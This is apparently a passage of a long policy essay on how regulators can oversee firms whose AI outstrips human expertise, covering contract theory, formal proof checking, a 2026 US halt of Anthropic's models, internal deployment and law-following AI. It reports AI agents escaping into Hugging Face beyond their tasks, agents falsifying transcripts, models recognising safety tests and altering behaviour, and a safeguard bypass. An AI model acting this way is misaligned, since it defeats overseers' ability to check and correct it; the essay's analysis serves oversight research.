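If the regulator offers 20, the firm accepts whether its cost is 10 or 20, so the public always keeps 40 − 20 = 20. If it offers 10, a high-cost firm refuses, so the public keeps 30 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 15. The regulator should therefore offer 20. A regulator with full knowledge would pay exactly the firm's cost, and the public would keep 30 or 20, an average of 25. Ignorance therefore costs the public 5 on average, which the low-cost firm takes as extra profit.

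If the high cost is 28, the regulator should offer 10 instead, because that leaves the public 15 on average, while an offer of 28 would leave it 12 every time. But half the time, the public then goes without a project worth 12 more than it costs. If the regulator knew the firm's cost, the public would get 21 on average. The regulator's ignorance therefore costs the public 6, and this time no one else gains that money.

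In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole assume a better-informed regulator, who can see what the firm spent but not whether high costs reflect a hard job or slack management. They suggest offering the firm a choice of contracts. An efficient firm will choose a fixed price, because it keeps whatever it saves. A firm facing a hard job will choose a contract that covers part of its costs. The regulator learns something about the firm from its choice.

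In these models, ignorance is expensive for the regulator, but only up to a limit. A regulator that always offers the highest possible cost will always get the project and will never overpay by more than the width of the cost range, which is 10 in the first example and 18 in the second. The regulator must know that range and be able to tell whether the firm delivered what it promised, but it doesn't need to know how the firm builds anything.

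### Possibilities the regulator has not considered

Suppose the firm's AI finds a way to do the job for 2, which the regulator never thought possible. The regulator still offers 20 and the public keeps 20. The firm profits by 18, which may be unfair, but the public is no worse off than the regulator expected.

Now suppose the cheap method also leaves a defect that no inspector would find and that later costs the public 100. The firm takes the 20, spends 2 and hands over something that looks like the project. The public ends up with 40 − 20 − 100 = −80, or −980 if the defect costs 1,000. The regulator had calculated that the public would keep 20 whichever of two costs the firm faced, but it had not considered the possibility of a hidden defect.

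A regulator that merely suspected a defect could limit the losses from its ignorance by holding back part of the payment or paying for a closer inspection. If it did not know the defect was possible, it would have no reason to take these precautions, and the losses would have no such limit.

The better-informed side can also choose what to disclose. In *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012), the economist Emel Filiz-Ozbay modelled an insurer that knows of risks its customer has never thought of. The insurer could mention these risks in the contract, but it sometimes does better by leaving them out. Competition can help, because another insurer that knows of the same risks may mention them to win the customer, but a firm far ahead of all its rivals would have no such competitor.

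People can partly protect themselves against actions they don't know are possible. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the economist Gabriel Carroll considered an employer who knows only some of the ways a worker could do a job. The employer judges each contract by the worst result it could produce, whatever other methods the worker might have. Carroll showed that the best contract by this standard pays the worker a fixed share of the value of the output.

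Say that a method known to both sides produces output worth $y_0$ on average and costs the worker $c_0$, and that the worker's share is $\alpha$. The worker can always earn $\alpha y_0 - c_0$ by using the known method, and will use a secret one only if it pays at least as well. Whatever method the worker chooses, then, the average output $y$ must satisfy $\alpha y \geq \alpha y_0 - c_0$. The employer keeps the rest of the output, so

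$$(1-\alpha)\,y \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\left(y_0 - \frac{c_0}{\alpha}\right).$$

In the project example, suppose the known method costs 10 and produces 40. If the regulator offers the firm half the output, the public keeps 20 when the firm uses the known method and an average of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 20) = 10$ when it uses any other. No other share guarantees as much. The guarantee holds even if the firm has a thousand methods the regulator has never heard of.

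The guarantee lets the regulator measure the firm's results without knowing its methods. It assumes that the regulator can measure the output and that the measure includes everything the public cares about. The hidden defect breaks this assumption, because a firm that gets half of the apparent value has a reason to make the output look better than it is. Carroll also sets the lowest possible output at zero, but if a secret method could do great damage, the firm would have to share in the losses as well as the gains, and no firm can pay more than it owns.

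### Checking work one could not do

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a short program called the kernel tests every step and rejects the proof if any fails. This works no matter who wrote the proof, even if no human can follow it. A regulator with an ordinary computer could therefore check proofs by a mathematician far more capable than any it could hire.

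Someone still has to read the statement being proved. If the Lean version of a theorem leaves out a condition or defines a term oddly, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Reading the statement is usually much less work than following the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those results by reading them, and a model can write manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can read them.

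Few of a regulator's questions can be stated formally. A computer can check a proof that a program sorts lists correctly because "sorted" has an exact definition, but nobody has exactly defined what it means for a model never to help anyone build a bioweapon.

Even without formal proof, some claims are easy to confirm but hard to rule out. One crash proves that a program has a fault, but the program may still have a fault after a million inputs that do not crash it. If a model misbehaves at a rate $p$, the chance that it passes all of $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without misbehaviour, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 is therefore still plausible. At that rate, a model that answers a million requests a day could misbehave nearly 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

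Nuclear inspectors seem better placed than people who test AI models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can count centrifuges, measure the mix of isotopes in a sample and look for traces of fissile material. They do not have to be better physicists than the people they inspect. Testing an AI model can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

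The contrast is less sharp than Rost makes it. Counting the centrifuges at one site does not prove that there is no second site, and the IAEA had to improve its methods after Iraq and Libya turned out to have secret programmes. AI also depends on hardware that an inspector can count. The number of chips a company has limits how much computation it can run, though not what its models can do with that computation.

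A bigger difference is that an AI model, unlike a centrifuge, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Rost cites evidence that leading models can recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour, much as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. An inspector would need a test that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

A regulator could use its own AI for some of this checking, but in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), weaker AI systems' success at overseeing stronger ones varied greatly by task.

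A regulator that can check only some kinds of work could accept only those kinds. For example, it might approve control software for a power station only if the firm supplied a formal proof that the software never exceeds certain limits. The firm would then lose the benefit of anything its AI could do but not prove. How large that loss would be depends on how much useful work can be put in a form the regulator can check, which nobody yet knows for superintelligent AI.

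### The power to halt

A regulator that cannot check a product may still be able to stop it. Rost's April 2026 study compares six arrangements that either govern AI now or serve as models for governing it. He rated each on the same six questions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. One question was whether anyone outside has enough authority to correct or halt the system. Another was legitimacy, meaning whether the people subject to decisions get reasons they could reasonably accept.

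| Arrangement | Power to correct or halt | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing algorithms in US courts | Adequate | Strained |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Strained |
| IAEA nuclear inspections (as a model for AI) | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Strained | Failing |

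According to Rost, the power to halt an AI system depends more on how well lawmakers designed the arrangement than on how well anyone understands the AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, rates highest because it can order recalls. The UK institute rates lowest because its staff, who know more about advanced models than most officials anywhere, cannot make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Voluntary commitments rate higher than the institute because a company can at least halt its own systems.

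An official can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works, but Rost thinks legitimacy requires understanding, because people cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot follow. He therefore expects legitimacy to suffer as AI improves, even under good laws.

He offers these patterns as hypotheses. He made every rating himself, and another analyst might have rated the borderline cases differently. The most capable AI in his sample is also subject to the weakest rules, so he cannot tell whether capable AI or weak rules caused the bad ratings. Without the IAEA, which does not govern AI, the arrangements have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, in order of increasing AI capability. Much of that rise comes from the voluntary commitments.

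Part of Rost's result also follows from the definitions. The power to halt counts as strong when a statute gives it to an outside body that has used it, so a well-designed law gets a good rating almost automatically. Legitimacy fails when private companies exercise something like public authority without democratic approval. The companies' commitments would fail this test even if their models were simple, so the rating is little evidence of whether people can follow the AI's reasoning.

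The FDA is also a poor test of whether an agency can halt what it does not understand. Most of the 1,250 or so AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 do one narrow task, which its reviewers can still assess, and none of them used generative AI. The UK institute has expertise but no authority. Rost's sample has no tested example of the reverse, though the US government came close to providing one two months later.

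### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block two of its models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received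 only verbal evidence.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on an "is informed" letter. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

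The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in the Amazon report, Fable had found some software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one of them. It adds that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can test the claim on models anyone can use.

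On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The company says that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tried the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. According to a Reuters report carried by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.

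So a government can stop a leading AI product in one evening without publishing any technical argument. That counts against the assumption that a regulator must understand a firm to restrain it. But how much the government understood is uncertain. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call. He said CAISI was the part of the department that assesses such risks.

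The episode also suggests that lifting a ban takes more knowledge than imposing one. Officials had to judge whether the danger had passed, and they relied on a filter the company had built and on CAISI's tests of it. If a model were so advanced that CAISI's tests meant little, officials would have to keep the ban indefinitely or take the company's word.

The power to halt models without understanding them is more useful when the stakes are higher. Suppose that 1 new model in 20 is dangerous and that holding back any model deprives the public of 10 units of benefit. If a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, an agency that cannot tell which models are dangerous should allow them all, because the average loss would be 5 units per model, compared with 10 if it stopped them all. If a dangerous model does 1,000 units of harm, the agency should stop them all, because allowing them would raise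 the average loss to 50. An agency that could identify the dangerous models would stop only those, for an average loss of 0.5. The power to halt is therefore very useful against a catastrophe and of little use against smaller harms, but even against a catastrophe, an agency without this knowledge has to stop the safe models along with the dangerous ones.

The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's code or internal numbers. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the order covered every foreign national. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The order worked as quickly as it did because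 Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

The threat of another such order may influence companies that never receive one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that the government lifted both companies' restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. That is close to Rost's distinction, since the government could halt the models without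 giving reasons the public could assess.

### Systems that never leave the company

Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the release, so officials already knew about the model. Researchers at Amazon had also been able to study it. The order allowed Anthropic's American staff to keep using both models. Officials would notice much less if a company kept its best model to itself and invited no such tests.

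Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how four sets of rules treat such models and found gaps in all of them:

- The EU AI Act appears to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. However, companies owe regulators a detailed report on a general-purpose model only when they put it on the market.
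- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use. They require quarterly summaries of it, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Officials receive the company's summary of the risks and not the test data behind it, and neither law provides for independent verification.
- A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and internal numbers. But they could enforce it only when a company released a model to outsiders, and they would have to know which companies to ask.

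Kwon and Casper describe the last problem as circular, because officials often need an investigation to get the information required to start one. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Companies can also change an internal AI model continuously, so a quarterly summary may describe a system that no longer exists. Some states are adding outside checks. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require the leading developers to hire independent auditors.

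Companies do not always understand what their internal systems are doing either. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026. The engineers did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even a prompt and honest report to the government in May would therefore have described odd traffic without saying that an escape was in progress.

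After a firm understands what has happened, the government still has to find out. In a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned what had happened months later, from the firm. Until then, it had no reason to use whatever powers it had.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in Persuasion, asks how a regulator would know that a company was developing a capability the law forbids. He thinks the United States currently depends on the good intentions of chief executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it are held by different parties, with nothing to connect them. On the evidence of June 2026, the authority to stop it may be the easiest of the three for a government to obtain, but the government would still need someone to tell it when to act.

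### Influence over the officials

Officials who have the knowledge and power to act may still decide not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A government may be just as reluctant to close an AI company that its economy relies on. Rozenshtein thought the Trump administration wanted a quick end to the Anthropic dispute because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry.

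AI companies already try to influence the rules that would let officials stop them. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers. It would have overridden some state laws on disclosure and testing, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. This is ordinary human lobbying, which officials know how to recognise.

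A firm could also use AI that is better than people at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for donation. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to donation experiments, that people often donate anyway, is weaker here because the canvassers would also have benefited from people's willingness to give.

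The experiments do not show that AI could persuade an official to neglect a duty. Many people already want to give to charity, and an official deciding whether to ban a model would also hear from colleagues, lawyers and the firm's rivals. But a firm could make its case repeatedly to many officials and learn which arguments worked.

Officials who understand a subject can resist a persuasive argument by finding the mistake in it, but those who cannot follow the subject have to judge the argument by how convincing it sounds, which persuasive AI would improve. A regulator's authority over a firm it does not understand is therefore less secure than the June episode suggests, because the firm would not have to defy an order if it could persuade officials that none was needed.

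It is harder to win over several people who must agree than one person who can decide alone. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter, unlike a decision on an export licence, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That makes it easier for the Commerce Department to act quickly, but a firm trying to prevent the next letter would also have fewer people to persuade.

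## What changes when a firm's experts are obedient AI instead of people

Officials who can stop a firm still need to know when to do so, and sometimes they find out from someone who has worked there. Employees know much of what an inspector would like to know, and a firm cannot fully control what they do with that knowledge. They take jobs elsewhere, testify under oath, complain to the authorities and sometimes refuse orders. A firm that replaced them with obedient AI could keep the expertise and prevent most of the leaks.

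### How knowledge leaves through people

Theranos, an American start-up, offered a wide range of blood tests that needed only a few drops from a finger. Erika Cheung joined the company in 2013, fresh out of college, and noticed that its quality-control tests kept failing. According to The Tech Worker Handbook's *What was the whistleblower's path to coming forward?*, senior managers told her nothing was wrong, she was instructed to delete certain data points, and the sheets where she recorded failed tests went missing. She left after seven months.

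A former employee took similar concerns to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. According to Entrepreneur, the complaint alleged that managers told staff in 2013 and 2014 to keep using the company's technology even though it gave "radically different results" within a single day. It also alleged that the laboratory had diluted tiny blood samples to make larger ones.

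CMS inspected the laboratory in 2015, partly for routine recertification and partly in response to a complaint. The inspectors found failings in the laboratory's blood analysis and other practices that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", according to Fortune (2016). In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and fined the company $10,000 a day for as long as the failings continued, according to The National Law Review.

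Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including the claim that managers told staff to keep testing despite signs of trouble. But the inspectors confirmed that the laboratory was unsafe. One employee with a few months' experience was able to narrow the regulator's information gap by supplying the decisive fact that the tests gave unreliable results. An inspector who knew that could look for the causes without understanding how the company's secret device worked.

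Expertise also moves when people change jobs. Heidy Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, where she criticises AI companies for ignoring safety procedures that other industries have long followed. Lawmakers can also question people who would not volunteer what they know, and an engineer under oath has to answer or risk a penalty. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026), and he promised hearings if his party won the House.

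A large workforce makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose 200 employees know of a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. If AI does the work and only five executives know, the chance falls to about 5%. Real employees do not decide independently, because they watch one another and fear the same managers, so even a large workforce can stay silent. Boeing's alarming simulator result never reached the regulator, and outside road tests, rather than employees, exposed Volkswagen.

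### What obedience closes off

An obedient AI would not resign in disgust or talk to a journalist unless the people commanding it wanted it to. A regulator could not recruit it, and could use it only if the firm sold access. The firm could give only the incriminating tasks to AI and leave everything else to people.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises the same problem in government. As AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. In 2024, some South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

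Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, explains in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* why such refusals matter even when they are rare. A leader who wants to seize power today needs many helpers, and because some of them have ethical standards, the leader has to offer a justification they can support. This rules out the most brazen plans. A leader with capable AI could replace the helpers and would no longer need the justification.

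Forethought thinks the same applies to companies, which have also needed large human bureaucracies that limited what one person at the top could do. It considers the danger greater in government, which is larger and has a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Still, a plan to mislead an inspector usually needs engineers, lawyers and people to prepare the documents, and someone has to give each of them a reason to take part, which would be unnecessary with obedient AI.

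Human employees also answer to the law for what they do at work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, quotes their observation that the law governing agents and employers developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. An accountant who falsifies the books can go to prison even if the boss ordered it, but a court can't imprison an AI model. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that an AI agent built only to do what its principal intends would by default lack other motives too, including concern for its reputation, dislike of being sued and a personal sense of right and wrong.

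### Records and copies as evidence

AI workers may leave much better evidence than people do. Forethought points out that AI systems create records automatically and "think out loud", since many write out their reasoning before they act. Other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. Forethought wants governments to keep comprehensive logs of their own AI use and treat them as official records.

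An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can learn this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX and had no comparable written record of each Boeing engineer's reasoning.

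Three people could not read all of this, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, but it also calls its AI readers "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript, which could make their summaries too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

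The investigators also had to check whether the records were complete. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to identify which agents had written the ones about the attack. They succeeded for only 3 of 15, which suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and then provided a fuller set. METR believes the final set covers a little over 90%. A regulator could use the same method to detect incomplete disclosure by any firm whose AI workers leave two sets of records that refer to each other.

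The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's computer systems but could not retrieve it themselves. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones that it had missed.

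OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July, the period that, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training or how far the security breach extended. "We don't know how deep that hack went into OpenAI systems," Kevin Frazier said on the panel Broadband Breakfast reported.

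OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

Most of these limits came from the terms of a voluntary invitation, so a law could change them. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets, but Khlaaf points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

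Existing law compels some disclosure. Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it such a report about another incident, involving a German wiki. Fortune reported that the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. Such a report also starts from the company's own understanding of what happened.

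If officials had the legal power to take a copy of a model, they could examine it in ways that no court can examine a human expert. They could ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, each time from the same starting point, and compare the answers. An engineer on the witness stand remembers the earlier questions, and may have forgotten the details or agreed on a story with colleagues. Officials could also recreate the situation they were investigating and see what the model did.

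A copy of a model would not usually remember the events under investigation, though. Officials would need logs of what the AI agent did, if the firm kept them. Forethought notes that government contracts for AI often require the supplier to retain no data. A firm that followed the same practice internally could hand over its model and still leave officials with little evidence of what the model had done. Logs would also be much less useful if advanced AI stopped reasoning in language people can read.

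How useful a copy would be to officials also depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys whoever is operating it, officials who took a copy would gain the firm's best expert and could use it to analyze the firm's files. If it obeys only certain executives, it might answer officials as those executives would want.

### Managers who do not understand their own AI

OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the investigators arrived, and METR says its own understanding and the company's evolved together. Staff cleaned up the AI agents' first breakout but missed another two days later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

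Executives who cannot follow their AI's work face the same expertise gap as regulators, but their advantage is that the AI obeys them. The argument from superintelligence usually leaves out this gap within the firm because it treats the firm as a single party that knows more than the regulator.

Suppose a firm's AI designs a new chemical process that no chemist can understand. The chief executive can ask the AI whether the process will harm people near the plant, and whether an inspector would find out. An obedient AI answers truthfully because the chief executive wants the truth. The chief executive can then order it to make the process safer or to hide the danger, still without understanding the chemistry. The inspector understands the process no better, and can get answers from the AI only if the firm allows it.

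Executives could also choose not to know how the AI carries out their orders. One who tells it to get a licence might then profit from a fraud without having intended it. Many crimes require proof of intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that intent cannot be straightforwardly applied to AI. The report on the law-following AI workshop describes a similar case, in which an AI carries out an innocent order by criminal means and it would be unjust to hold whoever gave the order fully responsible. If an employee had committed the fraud, prosecutors could charge the employee, who might testify against the executive in exchange for a lighter sentence.

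A firm gains less from commanding AI if the AI does not really obey, and today's AI does not always obey. According to METR, OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Executives who could not follow their AI's work might also be unable to tell whether it was obeying or only appearing to, and would then be relying on advice they could not check.

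Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, the executives would have little advantage if the regulator could put the same questions to the same model and get equally honest answers. Controlling the AI also wouldn't help them much where officials can measure the harm directly, as with exhaust fumes. The executives might also fail to ask about a danger they had never imagined, although they could order the AI to warn them about anything they would want to know. A regulator could order the firm to put a list of questions to its AI and submit the replies, but would have little reason to trust them if the AI would lie to officials whenever the firm told it to.

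### AI that puts the law above its owner

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require law-following agents, which refuse illegal orders, in high-stakes settings such as government. They also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it came to do with corporations. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few rules into code, as earlier legal scholars imagined, because AI can read laws as they are written. Future agents, they suggest, could look up relevant cases or consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

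On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly proposes legally requiring AI companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something else, and a third party would check that they complied.

A law-following AI would help a regulator a good deal wherever the law forbids firms to deceive officials or destroy evidence. It would refuse to falsify a safety test or delete a log that a court had demanded. But an AI can refuse to break the law without telling anyone about the order. If Theranos had used a law-following AI that declined to run the faulty tests, CMS might still not have known about them. Legislators could fix this by requiring the AI to report certain orders, or to answer officials' questions truthfully. The AI would then act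 as a whistleblower, but innocent businesses would also have to accept an AI that could report on them.

A superintelligent AI might also do a lot of harm without breaking any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some actions that are harmless when people take them could be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get round the rules that stop human traders from manipulating markets. A legislature can't close such a gap in the law until someone notices it, and the regulator would still know less than the firm.

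Someone also has to decide what obeying the law means. Judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's words or its purpose, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask which an AI should follow. Suppose a law requires a company to report every model it "releases". An AI that followed the words would help the company avoid reporting a model it used only internally, while one that followed the purpose might refuse. If the law didn't specify which approach the AI should take, the company would choose during training. The AI could instead act on its prediction of what a court would decide, but the court could correct a wrong prediction only if someone brought a case.

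Another question is how strict the AI should be. Workshop participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply so aggressively. An AI that refused to help with every technical breach would be tiresome to use, but if it were more lenient, someone would have to decide which breaches it could overlook.

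Workshop participants found the case for law-following AI stronger in government than in business, because courts can more easily hold a private company liable for harm. Some thought liability could give companies adequate incentives. Others doubted it, because insurers would often pay the damages. When insurers pay, liability makes companies more careful only if the insurers can price the risk or help reduce it, and insurance does not seem to have improved cybersecurity practices. An insurer would probably know no more than the regulator about the work of a firm with superintelligent AI, so liability could restrain that firm as weakly as it restrains a government.

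Companies may not build such AI unless they have to. Two computer scientists once predicted that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* notes that this rejection has not happened.

A legal requirement would also need a way to check compliance. *The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that unless outsiders can verify compliance, the proposal would reward AI that only appears to follow the law. Law exams cannot verify this, because an AI that knows the law well could still break it on the firm's orders. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that test questions can leak into training data and that developers may game the tests.

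Cotra's third party would therefore have to examine the training as well as the finished model, to make sure nobody had given the model a hidden loyalty. This might be easier than checking a superintelligent AI's work, because an auditor can read instructions and examples that people wrote and see what they teach. But if the firm's current AI wrote the training material for its successor, there would be far more than any person could read, and the auditor would need another AI to read it.

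## Which lessons from past regulation carry over

Regulators of cars, banks, aircraft and medicines have learned from methods that worked and from some that failed. The successful methods worked under particular conditions, and a firm with superintelligent, obedient AI would remove some of those conditions. Seven of the lessons have a counterpart in 2026 AI policy.

| Lesson | Condition | Holds or fails |
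|---|---|---|
| Measure results independently | Outsiders can measure the harm, and the product can't recognise the test | Holds for harms such as pollution; fails for abilities a model can hide |
| Make the firm prove safety before release | The firm gains nothing until release, and reviewers can judge the proof | Fails if the firm uses its AI in-house, though the burden of proof still helps |
| Approve a range of changes in advance and review anything outside it | Someone notices when a change falls outside the range | Holds for narrow products; doubtful for general-purpose models |
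| Station inspectors inside the firm | The inspectors can follow the work, and the firm can't send them away | Holds for an information gap; fails for an expertise gap |
| Hire from industry | People carry the expertise with them | Mostly fails |
| Do not delegate checks to the firm's own employees | Someone independent can do the check | Holds, and matters more |
| Act before the gap opens | Lawmakers can correct early mistakes | Holds, at the risk of bad rules that last |

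### Measuring results

The road tests that caught Volkswagen worked because anyone could measure a car's exhaust and the car's software could not detect the test instruments. Much of this would still apply to harm that a superintelligent AI caused outside the firm. An inspector can sample the river downstream of a chemical plant whether a person or an AI designed the plant's process, but might miss a poison that no chemist had catalogued.

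For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a test by an outside evaluator. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models, because there are more sources of variation. The people who tested Volkswagen's cars could use an ordinary road, where the harm occurred, but outsiders have no such place to test a model that a company uses only for its own research.

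Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR did not need better AI than Anthropic's to find these faults, but a superintelligent AI might write a report whose flaws no human reviewer would find.

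### Proof before release

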